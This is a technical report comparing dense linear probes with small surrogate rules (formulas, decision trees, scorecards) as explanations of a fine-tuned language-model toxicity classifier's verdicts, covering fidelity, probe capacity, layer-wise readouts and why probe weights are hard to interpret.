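# Dense linear probes and small rules as explanations of the same classifier decision

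## The classifier, the probe and the rule

A text classifier takes a piece of writing and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as toxic or non-toxic. Many classifiers are language models trained further on labelled examples, and they return only the label. To learn more about a decision, researchers can fit a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes before it outputs the label, or a short rule over a few named variables. Both can reproduce the model's decisions to some degree, but a person can do much more with the rule.

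Suppose someone posts "I absolutely hate these people, someone should burn their office down" under a news story, and a moderation model labels the comment toxic. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe and small rules to such a classifier, a small language model (Qwen3.5-0.8B, roughly 0.8 billion parameters) that they had fine-tuned to label online comments. The probe multiplies each of 1,024 numbers by its own weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. One of the rules combines four conditions, named *absolutely*, *angry*, *hate* and *viol* (the last presumably a piece of words like "violent"). A person can check in a few seconds which of the four hold for the comment.

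These conditions test the model's internal states rather than search the comment for keywords, although their names suggest a keyword search. For example, the condition *hate* holds when a readout of those states ranks the token "hate" near the top somewhere in the comment, even if the comment doesn't contain the word.

### Terms

The *source classifier* is the model whose decisions need explaining. It is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while an explanation is fitted to it. Its *verdict* on an input is the label it outputs, right or wrong, and the *gold label* is the label the dataset gives as correct. In the toxicity classifier above, the prompt ends with "Decision:", the model scores two label tokens (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), and the label with the higher score is the verdict.

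A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which feeds into the layers above. The toxicity classifier has 24 layers and its hidden states have 1,024 coordinates each, so a comment of 50 tokens produces 1,200 hidden states. Anyone who fits a probe has to choose which of these to use.

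A *dense linear probe* takes a hidden state h and outputs one label if

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b > 0

and the other label if not. Fitting the probe means finding weights w and an offset b that predict the label well on a set of examples. The word "dense" signals that every coordinate may carry a weight. A *sparse probe* may use only a few coordinates, or a few features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a handful of active features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained had 16,384 features each, with 32 active at a time. The features come with index numbers and no names, so a person has to look at the tokens that activate a feature to work out what it might stand for.

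A *surrogate rule* is a small model that somebody fits to reproduce the source classifier's verdicts. It can take the form of a logical formula, a decision tree or a scorecard. Gao and colleagues traced one held-out sentence through two of these forms, in a task where the verdict is positive or negative sentiment. Their formula outputs "positive" when

(*amazing* or not *nobody*) and not *bad* and not *dead* and not *worse*.

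For this sentence the conditions *amazing*, *bad* and *worse* hold. The condition *amazing* makes the bracket true, but *bad* and *worse* each make the whole formula false, so the output is "negative", which matches the classifier's decision. A decision tree could express the same logic by testing one condition at a time. If *bad* holds, it outputs "negative"; otherwise it tests *dead*, and so on.

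A *scorecard* gives each condition a signed weight, adds the weights of those that hold, and compares the sum with a threshold. In the same sentence, *amazing* contributes +1.093, *bad* −2.093 and *worse* −1.202, for a sum of −2.202. A fixed offset of −0.053 brings the score to −2.255, below the threshold of zero, so the scorecard also outputs "negative". In a scorecard, enough positive evidence can in principle outweigh a *bad*, whereas in the formula a single *bad* determines the output whatever else the sentence contains.

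The scorecard and the probe are both weighted sums with a threshold, but the scorecard has a few named yes-or-no terms, while the probe has 1,024 unnamed real-valued terms.

*Compactness* is how little one must write down to state an explanation in a fixed vocabulary of variables. Without a fixed vocabulary, anyone could name the probe's whole output "toxicity" and claim a rule with one condition. The *budget* K caps the number of variables a rule may use. The researcher uses a *construction split* of the data to set the probes' weights and the rules' conditions, then tests both on inputs outside it. For the toxicity task, Gao and colleagues had 2,400 construction examples and 600 test examples.

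### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is the share of held-out inputs on which an explanation gives the same verdict as the source classifier. *Accuracy* is the share on which it gives the gold label. The two come apart whenever the source classifier makes mistakes. Take ten invented comments and an invented rule which outputs "toxic" if *hate* or *viol* holds:

| | Comment | Gold label | Verdict | *hate* | *viol* | Rule |
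|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I hate you and your whole family | toxic | toxic | yes | no | toxic |
| 2 | Someone should break his legs | toxic | toxic | no | yes | toxic |
| 3 | People like her deserve a beating | toxic | toxic | yes | yes | toxic |
| 4 | What an idiot | toxic | toxic | no | no | non-toxic |
| 5 | Go back where you came from | toxic | non-toxic | yes | no | toxic |
| 6 | This damn printer is killing me | non-toxic | toxic | no | no | non-toxic |
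| 7 | Thanks, that was helpful | non-toxic | non-toxic | no | no | non-toxic |
| 8 | The bus was late again | non-toxic | non-toxic | no | no | non-toxic |
| 9 | I disagree with the ruling | non-toxic | non-toxic | no | no | non-toxic |
| 10 | Lovely photo of the harbour | non-toxic | non-toxic | no | no | non-toxic |

The source classifier is wrong on comments 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10. The rule is wrong only on comment 4, which gives it an accuracy of 9 out of 10. They disagree on comments 4, 5 and 6, so the rule's fidelity is 7 out of 10. The rule moderates these comments more accurately than the classifier, but it fails to explain three of the classifier's decisions. Two of those are mistakes, which are often what people want explained. A perfect copy of the classifier would have a fidelity of 10 out of 10 but an accuracy of only 8 out of 10.

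With two labels there is a simple relation between the quantities. The rule and the classifier agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Write a for the classifier's accuracy, r for the rule's accuracy and w for the share of inputs on which both are wrong. The share on which both are right is then a + r − 1 + w, and adding w once more gives

fidelity = a + r − 1 + 2w.

In the table, this is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 + 0 = 0.7. If the rule's one error had fallen on an input that the classifier also got wrong, w would have been 0.1 and fidelity 0.9, with both accuracies unchanged. A rule's accuracy therefore determines its fidelity only to within a range, and finding the exact value requires knowing how many of the classifier's errors the rule repeats.

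Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, makes the same distinction for networks that predict quantities instead of labels, measuring fidelity by R², the proportion of the variance in the network's output that a linear surrogate accounts for. Eshbaugh objects that people tend to assume a surrogate that tracks the network must also have captured what makes the network good at its task. Fidelity is agreement with a trained model, which may have learned something other than the pattern in the data.

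### Where the two methods come from

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer, without letting it affect the network's training. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and a bad score is more likely to come from the layer than from the fitting. Their probes predicted the images' correct classes, which this report calls gold labels, but they noted that probes could also test a layer for information about any other factor. Researchers have since applied probes to language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes a typical setup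 in which a probe after each layer predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Gao and colleagues changed the target again by fitting a probe to the model's own verdicts.

Rule extraction is about twenty years older. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) starts from the problem that people usually cannot understand what a neural network has learned. Its algorithm, TREPAN, queries the network for labels and uses them to train a decision tree that approximates it. Craven and Shavlik wanted these trees to be comprehensible and accurate as well as faithful to the network. Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) describes extraction as a learning task in which the trained network is the thing to be learned. TREPAN needs only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas a probe needs access to its hidden states. The rules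 in *J-Miner* combine the two approaches, since their conditions come from hidden states and they are fitted to the verdict.

### Three questions about one verdict

A probe's fidelity measures *decodability*, which is how well a given class of models can predict the label from the hidden state. Any claim about decodability has to specify that class. Alain and Bengio illustrate why by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file as hexadecimal digits. The printout contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, so high fidelity means that such a sum is enough to predict the label well.

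A linear probe's decision is not necessarily easy to state briefly. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with very many terms is not transparent merely because it is linear. One of his tests of transparency is whether a person could use the input and the model's parameters to work out every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. At ten seconds a product, the 1,024 products of the toxicity probe would take nearly three hours, and the person would still have very little idea of what had produced the total. Lipton held long rule lists and deep decision trees to the same standard. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call simplicity, meaning compact models with few features and few interactions, a widely used proxy for transparency. It is only a proxy because a rule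 with four conditions is still hard to follow if nobody knows what the conditions mean.

A linear probe cannot always decode a decision that has a short rule. For example, no threshold on a weighted sum of two conditions can reproduce the rule "toxic if exactly one of the two conditions holds". Conversely, a verdict that depends on a thousand cues, each with a little weight, may be perfectly readable by a probe but have no short statement.

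A probe or a short rule can predict the classifier's verdict without showing how the classifier computes it. Suppose a spam filter responds only to web links, and the messages with links in the test set are exactly those that contain the word "click". The rule "spam if *click*" then has perfect fidelity on that test set, even though the filter doesn't use the word. Similarly, a probe can pick up a trace of the verdict in the hidden state that the later layers don't use. To find out whether the classifier uses the word or the trace, somebody has to intervene, for instance by deleting "click" from the message or altering the hidden state, and see whether the verdict changes.

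## Why a linear probe can recover the verdict

A language-model classifier's final step is a weighted sum of its last-layer activations. The weights in that sum are therefore a linear probe with 100% fidelity at that layer, and anyone with the model's parameters can read them without fitting a probe. At earlier layers, such a probe may not exist, and a fitted one can look better than it is because it has so many weights to adjust.

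### The last layer

Let h be the last layer's output at the end of the prompt, where the model scores the two labels. The model normalizes h to keep its values in a steady range. It then scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the normalized state by that token's fixed output vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products (a dot product, written ·). Let u₁ and u₀ be the output vectors of the two label tokens.

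Qwen models, like many others, use root-mean-square (RMS) normalization. It divides every coordinate of h by the same positive number,

r(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h₁₀₂₄²) / 1024),

and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, a number that stays fixed after training. Write g for the list of gains and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The score of label 1 is u₁ · (g ⊙ h) / r(h), and the score of label 0 is the same with u₀ in place of u₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

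score₁ − score₀ = ((u₁ − u₀) ⊙ g) · h / r(h).

The verdict is label 1 when this difference is positive. Since r(h) is always positive, dividing by it cannot change the sign, so the verdict is label 1 exactly when

w · h > 0, with w = (u₁ − u₀) ⊙ g.

This is a dense linear probe with 1,024 weights and an offset of zero.

In a made-up example with three coordinates, h = (2, −1, 2), g = (1, 2, 0.5), u₁ = (0.5, 0.2, 1.0) and u₀ = (0.1, 0.6, 0.4). Then u₁ − u₀ = (0.4, −0.4, 0.6), and multiplying by the gains g gives the probe's weights, w = (0.4, −0.8, 0.3). The probe's sum is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2. The model's scores are 0.92 for label 1 and −0.35 for label 0, a difference of 1.27. This difference is the probe's sum divided by r(h) = 1.73. Since r(h) is positive, the sum and the difference have the same sign, so the probe and the model both output label 1.

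A perfect test score is therefore unsurprising for a probe that reads this state, and Gao and colleagues' dense probe for toxicity achieved one. An imperfect score would be more surprising, because the weights w already recover the verdict from this state. If a last-layer probe reaches only 97%, the missing 3% comes from how the probe was fitted.

In practice, fitting can miss a good linear decoder even when one exists. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared fitted probes with the networks' own linear decoders in small networks up to 400 units wide. Each network's decoder was in the class of probes being searched, so the best probe in that class had to be at least as good. Yet in every network trained with a fourth-power loss above a certain width, the fitted probe did worse than the network's own decoder, even on the validation score that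 the search was supposed to maximize. Borobia and colleagues concluded that their comparison measured the fitting, not what a linear map can express. Anyone probing a last layer can avoid confusing the two by computing w from the parameters and testing it alongside the fitted probe.

### Other normalizations

Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalization. It subtracts the average of h's coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation σ(h), multiplies by the gains and finally adds a fixed vector β. Subtracting the average from h has the same effect on the dot product as subtracting the average of w from each coordinate of w. Write v for w after that subtraction. The score difference becomes

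score₁ − score₀ = v · h / σ(h) + c, with c = (u₁ − u₀) · β,

and the verdict is label 1 when v · h > −c σ(h). If c is zero, this is again a linear probe. Otherwise the threshold moves with the state. With c = 0.5, a state whose standard deviation is 1 has a threshold of −0.5, while one whose standard deviation is 3 has a threshold of −1.5, and no single offset is right for both. A probe on h could then go wrong on states near the boundary. The same thing happens under RMS normalization if the model adds a separate constant to each label's score.

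A linear probe that reads the state after normalization can always reproduce the verdict exactly, because the label scores are weighted sums of the normalized state (plus constants, in some models). This holds whichever normalization the model uses.

Whether a probe reads the vectors before or after normalization can matter much more than a shifting threshold. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a toy model, no linear boundary separates the internal vectors for true and false statements before normalization, but one does afterwards if the two kinds of vector differ in length. For example, suppose the true statements sit at −3 and 3 on a line and the false ones at −1 and 1, so no single threshold separates them. Give every point a second coordinate of 1 and divide each resulting vector by its length. The second coordinate is now 0.32 for the true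 statements and 0.71 for the false ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The division has turned a difference in length into a difference along the second coordinate. RMS normalization has no such effect on the last-layer verdict, because the boundary w · h = 0 passes through the origin and changing a vector's length cannot move it across.

### Earlier layers

Each layer of the model adds its output to the hidden state that it receives. If h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, the final state is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, and so

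w · h = w · h_ℓ + w · (what the later layers add).

If the later additions rarely change the sign, w can already recover the verdict at layer ℓ. But the additions depend nonlinearly on h_ℓ, and also on the hidden states at other positions, which may hold information the model still needs. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee that w, or any other set of weights, can recover the verdict from h_ℓ, so researchers have to test whether it can.

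Gao and colleagues did this with the Jacobian lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of the final state changes when each coordinate of an earlier state changes slightly. It differs from text to text, so they averaged it over passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They multiplied h_ℓ by the average Jacobian J_ℓ to estimate the final state, then applied the classifier's own normalization and output vectors to score each label. The label with the higher score is the lens's prediction of the verdict from layer ℓ.

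By the same algebra as before, this guess is label 1 exactly when w · (J_ℓ h_ℓ) > 0. This is equivalent to (J_ℓᵀ w) · h_ℓ > 0, where J_ℓᵀ is J_ℓ with rows and columns exchanged. The lens's label readout is therefore a linear probe too, with 1,024 weights and no offset. Its weights are computed from the model's parameters and some encyclopedia text, without using any verdicts.

The toxicity classifier has five sister classifiers, each fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, and the layers of all six are numbered 0 to 23. On held-out inputs the readout's agreement with the final verdict rises abruptly in the middle of the network:

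| Task | Share of the commoner verdict | Label readout at layer 14 | Agreement stays at 95% or more from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 60.3% | layer 15 |
| IMDB film reviews | 52.2% | 54.7% | layer 15 |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 55.8% | layer 15 |

At layer 14, the readout is hardly better than always guessing the more common verdict, and for toxicity it is slightly worse. At layer 15, it agrees with the classifier at least 95% of the time, and it stays at or above that level through layer 22, the second-to-last layer. Sarcasm detection also reaches this level at layer 15, formality detection at layer 14, and SMS spam detection at layer 10. Agreement averaged over layers 17 to 22 is between 99.1% and 99.8% for each of the six tasks.

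A single text message about a salon, which the classifier wrongly calls spam, shows the change in more detail. The lens's score difference, positive for spam, is +0.31 at layer 10, −0.38 at layer 12 and +0.56 at layer 14, so the prediction switches between spam and not spam by small margins. The difference then rises to +4.31 at layer 16 and +10.44 at layer 20.

The verdict may still be readable at layer 14, because the lens uses only one particular set of weights, and the best linear probe at that layer must do at least as well. Part of the lens's error may also come from its threshold. For IMDB reviews whose final verdict is label 1, the median layer at which the readout settles is 15. For reviews whose verdict is label 0, it is layer 0. The readout changes its label only 0.5 times per review on average. We would see roughly this pattern if the lens output label 0 for almost every review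 until layer 15, then switched once on the half that end up as label 1. Before that switch, the lens may still give higher scores to the future 1s than to the future 0s, in which case a better offset would separate many of them. The agreement figures can't show whether it does.

Fitted readers succeed at earlier layers than the label readout. Gao and colleagues fitted scorecards with 16 conditions to the verdicts, using layer 14 alone, and these reached 83.0% fidelity on sentiment, 87.7% on IMDB and 89.0% on toxicity. The comparison isn't clean, because the scorecards use the positions of the text itself, while the label readout uses only the end of the prompt. So by layer 14 the model has computed much of what determines the verdict, but it may not yet have moved that information to the end of the prompt. A dense probe fitted there would help settle this.

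### Enough weights to fit almost anything

A probe with a thousand adjustable weights may match the verdicts it was fitted on simply because it could have matched any set of verdicts. The lens doesn't have this problem because it isn't fitted.

If each of N points is given one of two labels, there are 2ᴺ possible labellings. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), Thomas Cover calculated how many of these a linear boundary can produce. The offset is treated here as one more weight, on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so a probe on 1,024 coordinates has n = 1,025 free parameters. The points are also assumed to be in general position, meaning that no n of them are linearly dependent.

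Cover's argument adds the points one at a time. Every labelling that was possible for the first N points remains possible with at least one label on the new point. Both labels are possible if some boundary that produces the old labelling can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one parameter, so the number of labellings with this freedom is the count for N points and n − 1 parameters. Hence

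C(N + 1, n) = C(N, n) + C(N, n − 1),

and since a single point can have either label, C(1, n) = 2. Working this out step by step gives

C(N, n) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1)],

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, write the same count as 2ᴺ minus the labellings that fail.

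According to the formula, a linear probe with two weights and an offset can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in a plane. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. These are the rule "toxic if exactly one of the two conditions holds" and its reverse.

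Dividing C(N, n) by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that are linearly separable. It equals the probability of getting at most n − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes it easy to compute for a probe with 1,025 parameters:

| Number of examples | Share of labellings a probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 1,025 | all |
| 1,194 | all but fewer than one in 10¹³⁰ |
| 2,000 | 87% |
| 2,050 | 50% |
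| 2,100 | 14% |
| 2,200 | 0.07% |
| 2,400 | about 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The share is one half when there are exactly twice as many examples as parameters, and it falls from nearly all to nearly none within a few hundred examples of that point. J-Miner's construction split for SMS spam, with 1,194 examples, is below that point, and its splits for the other five binary tasks, with 2,400 examples each, are above it.

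A perfect fit on the SMS split would be worthless as evidence, because a dense probe could match all 1,194 verdicts even if they were replaced with coin tosses. The same recursion gives the share of labellings that leave the next point's label open as C(N, n − 1) / C(N, n), which is practically 1 for 1,194 examples. For nearly every labelling, then, some perfectly fitting probes would classify the next message as spam and others would classify it as legitimate.

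A probe has almost no chance of fitting 2,400 coin tosses perfectly, so a perfect fit to the verdicts does show that they have some linear structure. But an imperfect fit can still overstate what the probe has learned. Suppose someone codes 2,400 coin tosses as +1 and −1 and fits a probe to them by least squares. The fitted value for each example is a mixture of all the labels, in which the example's own label has an average weight of 1,025/2,400 = 0.427. The other labels contribute noise with a standard deviation of about √(0.427 × 0.573) = 0.495. If the weight is spread evenly over the examples, the probe gets the right sign for about 81% of the examples it was fitted to, even though there is nothing to learn.

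A probe may be able to fit fewer labellings of real hidden states than these numbers suggest, because the states may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei proved that if the points span only r dimensions, the number of separable labellings cannot exceed C(N, r), however many coordinates the points have. If the SMS states, with the extra coordinate included, spanned 300 dimensions instead of 1,025, the halfway point would drop from 2,050 to 600 examples, and a probe could fit almost none of the labellings of 1,194. Häberle and Bölcskei also extended Cover's result to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces, where the halfway point is twice the dimension spanned by the smallest piece. Hidden states probably only approximate this structure, and a little scatter in every direction is enough to restore general position in theory. But a probe would need very large weights to exploit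 the scatter, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages that. In practice a probe's capacity therefore depends on the data and the penalty as well as on the number of weights, so Cover's count is best treated as a warning about what could happen.

A probe can fit the construction split by memorizing it, so only its held-out fidelity is evidence that it recovers the verdict. A probe that has memorized coin-toss labels gets about half of new ones right, whatever its capacity. J-Miner's test sets have 300 examples for SMS and 600 for each of the other tasks. A probe that agrees with all 600 verdicts has, at 95% confidence, a true fidelity of at least 99.5% on inputs of the same kind, and one that agrees with all 300 has at least 99%. These bounds hold only if nobody used the test set to choose the layer or the size of the penalty.

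### Checks on a probe's capacity

Held-out fidelity shows whether a probe predicts the verdict, but some of the probe's accuracy may come from its own learning rather than from the hidden state. Researchers who probed language models for grammar around 2019 and 2020 worried about this a lot, and three of their proposals are still the standard references.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, every word type gets a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 17. Nothing in language predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorizing each word's tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network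 both tagged about 97% of words correctly. On the control task, the linear probe reached about 71% and the network about 93%, which gives selectivities of roughly 26 and 4 points. The linear probe was a much safer choice because it matched the network's accuracy on the real task with far less ability to memorize.

Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't carry over directly to verdicts, because it relies on the same words recurring in the training and test data, so that a probe can score well by memorizing their labels. Whole comments seldom recur. If each comment had a random label, every probe would score about 50% on held-out comments, and selectivity would equal fidelity minus 50 points. A useful control would assign random labels to something that does recur, such as the opening word, and give all comments that begin with the same word the same label. A cruder option is to shuffle the verdicts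 and see how well the probe fits the construction split, which measures its capacity on the actual hidden states without assuming they are in general position.

Another option is to randomize the model and keep the fitting procedure the same. Borobia and colleagues did this in 2026 with sparse autoencoders. They had found more interference between features in 40 published autoencoder and network weight matrices than in random matrices of the same shape. To test whether the fitting had caused this, they trained autoencoders by one recipe on a language model and on a randomly initialized copy of it. In all ten pairs of layers, the interference in the random copy was close to the minimum, which suggests that the excess came from something the model had learned. Similarly, fitting a probe on a randomly initialized copy of the toxicity classifier to the real classifier's verdicts would show how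 much of the fidelity comes from word information that any network of that shape passes along.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how few bits one person needs to send the labels to another when both have the hidden states. In one version, the *online code*, the sender transmits the first block of labels without using a probe, which takes one bit per label if there are two possible labels. Both people then fit the same probe to that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one, where each label takes −log₂ *p* bits if the probe gave it probability *p*. They refit the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat this for each remaining block. The total number of bits is the *description length*. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a large description length even if it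 ends up accurate.

Two probes can have the same final accuracy but need codes of very different lengths. Suppose two hypothetical probes are each used to encode 2,400 verdicts, and both end up giving the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, which takes about 0.15 bits per verdict. If the first reaches that level after 100 examples, at one bit per verdict until then, its code takes about 100 + 2,300 × 0.15 ≈ 450 bits. If the second learns nothing until it has seen 1,200 examples, its code takes about 1,380 bits. Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks and found cases in which a probe was about as accurate on random tags as on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Their results also depended less on probe size than accuracy did. The length of a rule can be counted in bits too, so description length offers a common unit for probes and rules.

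*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), by Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues, supplies the general definition behind all this. Choose a class V of allowed predictors, such as linear probes. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average cost in bits, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, that a member of V can reach without seeing the input, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest it can reach when it sees X. The *usable information* that X holds about Y is the difference,

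I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which processing cannot increase. Xu and colleagues showed that when V is more limited, processing can increase usable information, such as by decrypting a message. Converting Alain and Bengio's hexadecimal printout back into a photograph would also increase it.

A fixed computation determines the verdict from the text, so later layers add no Shannon information about it, but they can make more of that information usable by a linear probe. In the toxicity test set, the more common verdict makes up 57.2% of the total, so a probe that cannot see the hidden state has an average log loss of at least 0.985 bits per verdict. At the last layer, the weights w always give the right sign, so multiplying them by an ever larger number pushes the predicted probabilities towards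 0 and 1 and the loss towards zero. The final state therefore holds all 0.985 bits in linearly usable form. How much of that is already usable at layer 14 is unknown, because Gao and colleagues tried only one set of weights with the lens and recorded whether its guesses were right, not how many bits they would save.

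## Why the probe's weights do not read as a rule

Even if a dense probe passes all of these checks and agrees with the toxicity classifier on every new comment, its 1,024 weights do not read as a rule. The coordinates have no fixed meanings, a coordinate that carries no information about the verdict can have a large weight, and very different weights could have worked just as well. One can ignore the weights and treat the probe as a single variable, but a rule that uses only that variable tends to repeat the verdict.

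### Coordinates without meanings

Take the best case, in which the verdict depends on one coordinate and the rule is "toxic if h₁ > 0". The probe's weights are then w = (1, 0, …, 0). A rotation Q turns every vector about the origin and leaves all lengths and angles as they were, so

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h.

Rotating the hidden states and the probe's weights together does not change the label the probe outputs for any comment. In a plane, a 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). In 1,024 dimensions, some rotation turns (1, 0, …, 0) into 1,024 weights of 1/32 each, so a rule with one term becomes an equivalent sum of 1,024 terms.

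An engineer could apply the same rotation to the classifier itself by rotating everything that the layers add to the hidden state and reversing the rotation wherever a layer reads it. RMS normalization still works because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and the engineer can move the gains into the matrices that follow. Two classifiers could therefore return identical scores for every text, even though a probe needs one nonzero weight for the first and 1,024 for the second.

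*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proved a general version of this for ridge probes, which minimize squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Two sets of hidden states of the same width give the same predictions, for every possible labelling of the examples, exactly when one set is a rotation of the other (possibly with a reflection). The predictions of ridge probes therefore can't be used to identify which axes the hidden states use. A penalty on the weights' absolute values, commonly used to get a sparse probe, does depend on the axes, because it favours zero weights in the researcher's chosen coordinates.

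Some parts of a network have preferred axes. Inside each layer, the model computes neuron activations by applying a nonlinear function to each number in a list separately, so rotating the list before that step would change the result. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, argued that this makes single neurons more likely to have individual meanings, whereas nothing in the architecture aligns features with the coordinates of the hidden state. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, they found neurons that seemed to respond to one property, such as whether the text is Python code. Many neurons in the early layers responded to many unrelated phrases.

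Such mixing is unavoidable when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. For a small example, Borobia and colleagues used three vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Let them stand for three features of a comment:

- insult: (1, 0)
- threat: (−0.5, 0.87)
- slur: (−0.5, −0.87)

The hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the features present. All three features affect its first coordinate, and no rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are only two axes.

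A linear readout can still detect the features. The test for an insult is the dot product of the hidden state with (1, 0), which is 1 for an insult alone, −0.5 for a threat alone, 0.5 for an insult with a threat, and −1 for a threat with a slur. A threshold of 0.25 classifies all four cases correctly, and by symmetry the same method works for the other two features. It fails only when all three features are present, because their vectors cancel and the hidden state is the same as when none are present.

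The interference shrinks in larger spaces. If a model packs F features into d dimensions, and each readout is scaled to give 1 for its own feature, then the squared interference between two features is on average at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For three features in a plane, this minimum is 1/4, the square of the ±0.5 above. For 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions, as in the autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained, it is about 0.0009, or 0.03 per pair before squaring. If 32 equally strong features are active and their interference has random sign, the other 31 add noise of about √31 × 0.03 ≈ 0.17 to a reading of 1, so a threshold of one half would usually work. Real dictionaries come fairly close to the minimum. The 40 published matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. Superposition can therefore mix thousands of features into every coordinate and still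 leave each feature easy for a probe to decode.

The same probe can be very short in a different vocabulary. The last-layer probe from the previous section, w = (u₁ − u₀) ⊙ g, has 1,024 terms in hidden coordinates. If the vocabulary consists of the tokens' output vectors, it has only two, the vector for label 1 minus the vector for label 0. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a similar translation for directions at earlier layers. The Jacobian lens supplies one vector per token, and a search procedure called gradient pursuit approximates the direction as a sum of a few of these vectors with positive weights. The length of a probe depends on the vocabulary as well as on the decision. The two-term version is useless as an explanation, because it is equivalent to saying that the classifier outputs 1 when it scores 1 above 0.

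### Large weights on irrelevant coordinates

Naming every coordinate would not be enough, because a probe's weights do not show which coordinates carry information about the verdict. Brain researchers met this problem in a setting where the coordinates do have meanings, since each one is a measurement at a known place in or on the head. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained it with two measurements,

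x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has the weights (1, −1).

Suppose x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is +1 for toxic comments and −1 for the rest, in equal shares, and d is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. The sign of x₁ alone matches the label 63% of the time, the sign of x₂ alone matches it 50% of the time, and the sign of x₁ − x₂ always matches it. x₂ is unrelated to toxicity and is useful only because subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise. Someone who read the weights as a scorecard would wrongly conclude that x₂ counts against toxicity as strongly as x₁ counts for it.

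The irrelevant measurement can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in x₁, but the noise in x₁ and x₂ is correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). With their numbers, adding x₂ raises the accuracy from about 93% to 99%. They also note that a measurement with a strong signal can have a weight of zero or the wrong sign.

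Their remedy is to convert the weights into an *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly the probe's output is present in each coordinate. For a probe with one output,

a = Σw / Var(w · x),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. Entry j of a is the covariance of coordinate j with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. For several outputs the formula becomes A = ΣWS⁻¹, where W has one column of weights per output and S is the outputs' covariance matrix. In the example with s and d, the variances are 1 and 9, so

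Σ = [10, 9; 9, 9] and Σw = (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0).

The output's variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), with zero for the irrelevant measurement. In the other example, the same calculation turns the weights (1, 2) into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

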